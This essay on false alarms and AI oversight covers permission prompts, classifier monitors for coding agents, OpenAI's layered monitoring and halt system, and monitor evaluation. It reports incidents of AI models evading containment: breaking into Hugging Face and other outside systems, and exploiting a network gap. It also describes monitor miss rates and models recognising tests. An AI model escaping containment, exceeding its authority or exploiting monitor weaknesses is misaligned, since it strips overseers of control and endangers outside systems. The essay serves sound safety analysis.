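Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs with John Knight, gives engineers most of the credit for keeping false alarms from leading to disaster. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the builders of nuclear command systems succeeded by keeping them simple. Her best example is the protection of bombs against accidental detonation. Designers isolated the detonator from stray electricity, made it respond only to a signal that no accident is likely to produce, and ensured that a fire or crash would disable the weapon before destroying these protections. They relied on simple mechanical parts and avoided software.

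Leveson wants future command systems to use as little software as possible and no AI, because she thinks nobody can establish that AI is trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future.

Her case is stronger for bombs than for warning systems. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 resulted from poor engineering: tests were run on the live system, and a standard error check was left out. People with access to other data prevented the consequences. The false alarms do fit her broader argument that many accidents now come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the probe crashed. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. In effect, a detector raised a false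 alarm and triggered an automatic response that nobody was in a position to question.

### When a person only approves

Many organizations promise to prevent such accidents by keeping a "human in the loop". In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, calls this reassurance dangerously misleading. He argues that a person whose only job is to approve what a machine proposes becomes less attentive and gradually loses the skill to supervise it.

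His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always without harm. When the software really malfunctioned, they pressed the key as usual. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

The officers at NORAD did better than Therac-25 operators largely because of their circumstances rather than their character. They could look at the sensors, whereas a Therac-25 operator had only the machine's own message. Serious alarms were also much rarer at NORAD, so officers had not learned to dismiss them by reflex.

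Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. The 3 percent figure does not prove that users are inattentive, because most individual requests are probably harmless. The developer site Hyrax describes an experiment that provides better evidence of inattention. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

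Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it has an interest in the result, but a different test seems unlikely to raise a 5 percent catch rate to a useful level. Dickerson goes further, saying that an illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight. That is true if the owners give an agent more access because they believe somebody is checking it. Otherwise, catching 5 percent is still slightly better than catching none. People seem more useful when they review whole plans, which come up less often than permission requests and give them something to think about.

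### Automated review of AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative to asking the user to approve each action. A classifier, also an AI model, reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive steps such as mass file deletion. A quick first stage screens every action, and a slower second stage examines those the first flags. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own measurements.

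| Test cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but adds misses, as the arithmetic of combining two detectors predicts. If one action in 10,000 really oversteps, even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent means that only about one block in 50 is justified. Users can tolerate this because a wrong block usually causes little more than a delay. With only 52 examples, the miss rate for real cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

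OpenAI monitors its most advanced models during training, testing and use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the first detectors read the numbers inside the model as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

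This layered design is a reasonable answer to the base-rate problem, and Anthropic has shown that it can work on a very large scale. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems because a configuration mistake connected them to the internet, though their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them.

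The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. By the formula for failure-free tests, finding all four is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53 percent. An earlier search had missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026 and was not found until August. That search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, so a better detector would not have found the incident.

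### From alert to halt

Monitoring matters when containment fails, as OpenAI learned in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's changes. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that frontier training now runs without internet access, behind several layers of isolation. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. This resembles the in-line testing that the Eastport panel wanted for satellites. OpenAI has a large advantage over SDI's engineers, who could not have Soviet commanders attack their simulator, because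 it can test its containment with the same models it has to contain, although the tests are less informative about the next, stronger model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each time a job requests more output, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission. They store the answer briefly to save time, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests. This default is acceptable for OpenAI because an unnecessary halt only delays research. The designers of a missile shield could not have chosen it, since shutting down the shield would leave the country undefended.

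The slowest step so far has been deciding whether to stop the agent. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job. A faster halt system would have saved almost none of that time. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

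OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Removing the human decision makes sense here because "reached the internet" is much easier to specify than "behaved harmfully", and a mistaken halt does little harm. Somebody still has to judge vaguer warnings, but the 30-minute rule at least puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

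### Planted cases and the real one

Until a real incident happens, developers have to test a monitor on invented ones, and the results depend heavily on who invents them. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer who tested the monitor only on the easiest set would have measured a miss rate about one-hundredth of that on the hardest set.

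The Claude Code classifier's miss rate shows a similar spread. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed real cases at three times the rate of artificial data thefts, though the two sets involved different kinds of behavior. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. The classifier failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81 percent, and wrongly blocked about 20 percent of the acceptable ones. The 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent can both be correct because they describe different mixes of cases. Neither is a general miss rate for the classifier or predicts how it would perform in a kind of incident that has never happened.

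OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways to make tests more realistic: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red teams and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are real, but they are few, and the developer has usually already fixed their causes. Audits examine ordinary traffic, so they can find incidents the monitor missed and nobody thought to simulate. But to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million unflagged sessions contains a serious incident, auditors would have to examine about three million of these sessions without finding such an incident. They would need AI to do most of the reading, and it might miss the same things as the monitor.

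Test cases also tend to be short. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and it built a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to check it. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, a difficulty that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses together with whether test results carry over to real use. If the model then behaves differently, the planted case is unrepresentative even if it copies every outward detail of a real one.

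### Routine misuse and a first serious failure

A monitor of AI agents rates quite differently on OTA's seven grounds for trust for everyday problems than for the first failure that does grave harm. As with cyberdefense, these ratings are judgments.

| Ground for trust | Routine misuse and mistakes | First serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive use and abuse | Yes | No |
| Predictable environment | Partly | No |
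| Cheap failures | Mostly | No |
| Stable requirements | Partly | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Partly | No |
| Simple design | No | No |
| Disciplined development | Varies | Varies |

AI agents overstep their instructions often enough for developers to collect examples. Users usually notice and complain when their files disappear, so developers also learn about some of the cases the monitor missed. A monitor can therefore improve through use and repair, as the telephone network did. The environment and the requirements are only partly stable, however, because new models fail in new ways and developers have to keep up with them.

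A serious failure can provide the same kind of feedback if it is small enough. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and responded by extending its monitoring and rebuilding its containment. The September incident then revealed another gap but did little harm. Developers who investigate such incidents have real evidence that SDI's designers would never have had.

But the first grave failure may not follow a series of milder ones of the same type. A more capable model might do something that no detector scores as suspicious, or do it faster than people can decide to stop it. A monitor's long record with deleted files and reused passwords would then be a poor guide to its performance. Developers might not notice the failure, either. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by its own model, even though the evidence was in transcripts it already had.

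Disciplined development is the ground that the companies can most easily improve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration. These are structured arguments from evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and the paper acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard.

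Such an argument could go further for some parts of the system than for others. Engineers can specify exactly what a halt system must do, and they can test it on any working day by stopping a real job and timing how long it takes to stop. They can also check, perhaps by proof, that no job receives output without permission. For testing the detector that triggers a halt, they have only past incidents and invented ones.
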